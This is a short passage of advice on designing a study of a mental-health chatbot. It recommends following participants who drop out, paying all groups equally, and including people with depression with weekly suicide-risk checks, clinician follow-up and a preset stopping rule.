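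Researchers should keep collecting data from people who stop using the chatbot, and should pay every group the same for answering. They would also need to include people with depression, since excluding them would recreate the gap. Including them requires weekly questions about suicidal thoughts, a clinician who phones anyone at risk, and a preset rule for stopping the study in any group that is clearly getting worse.
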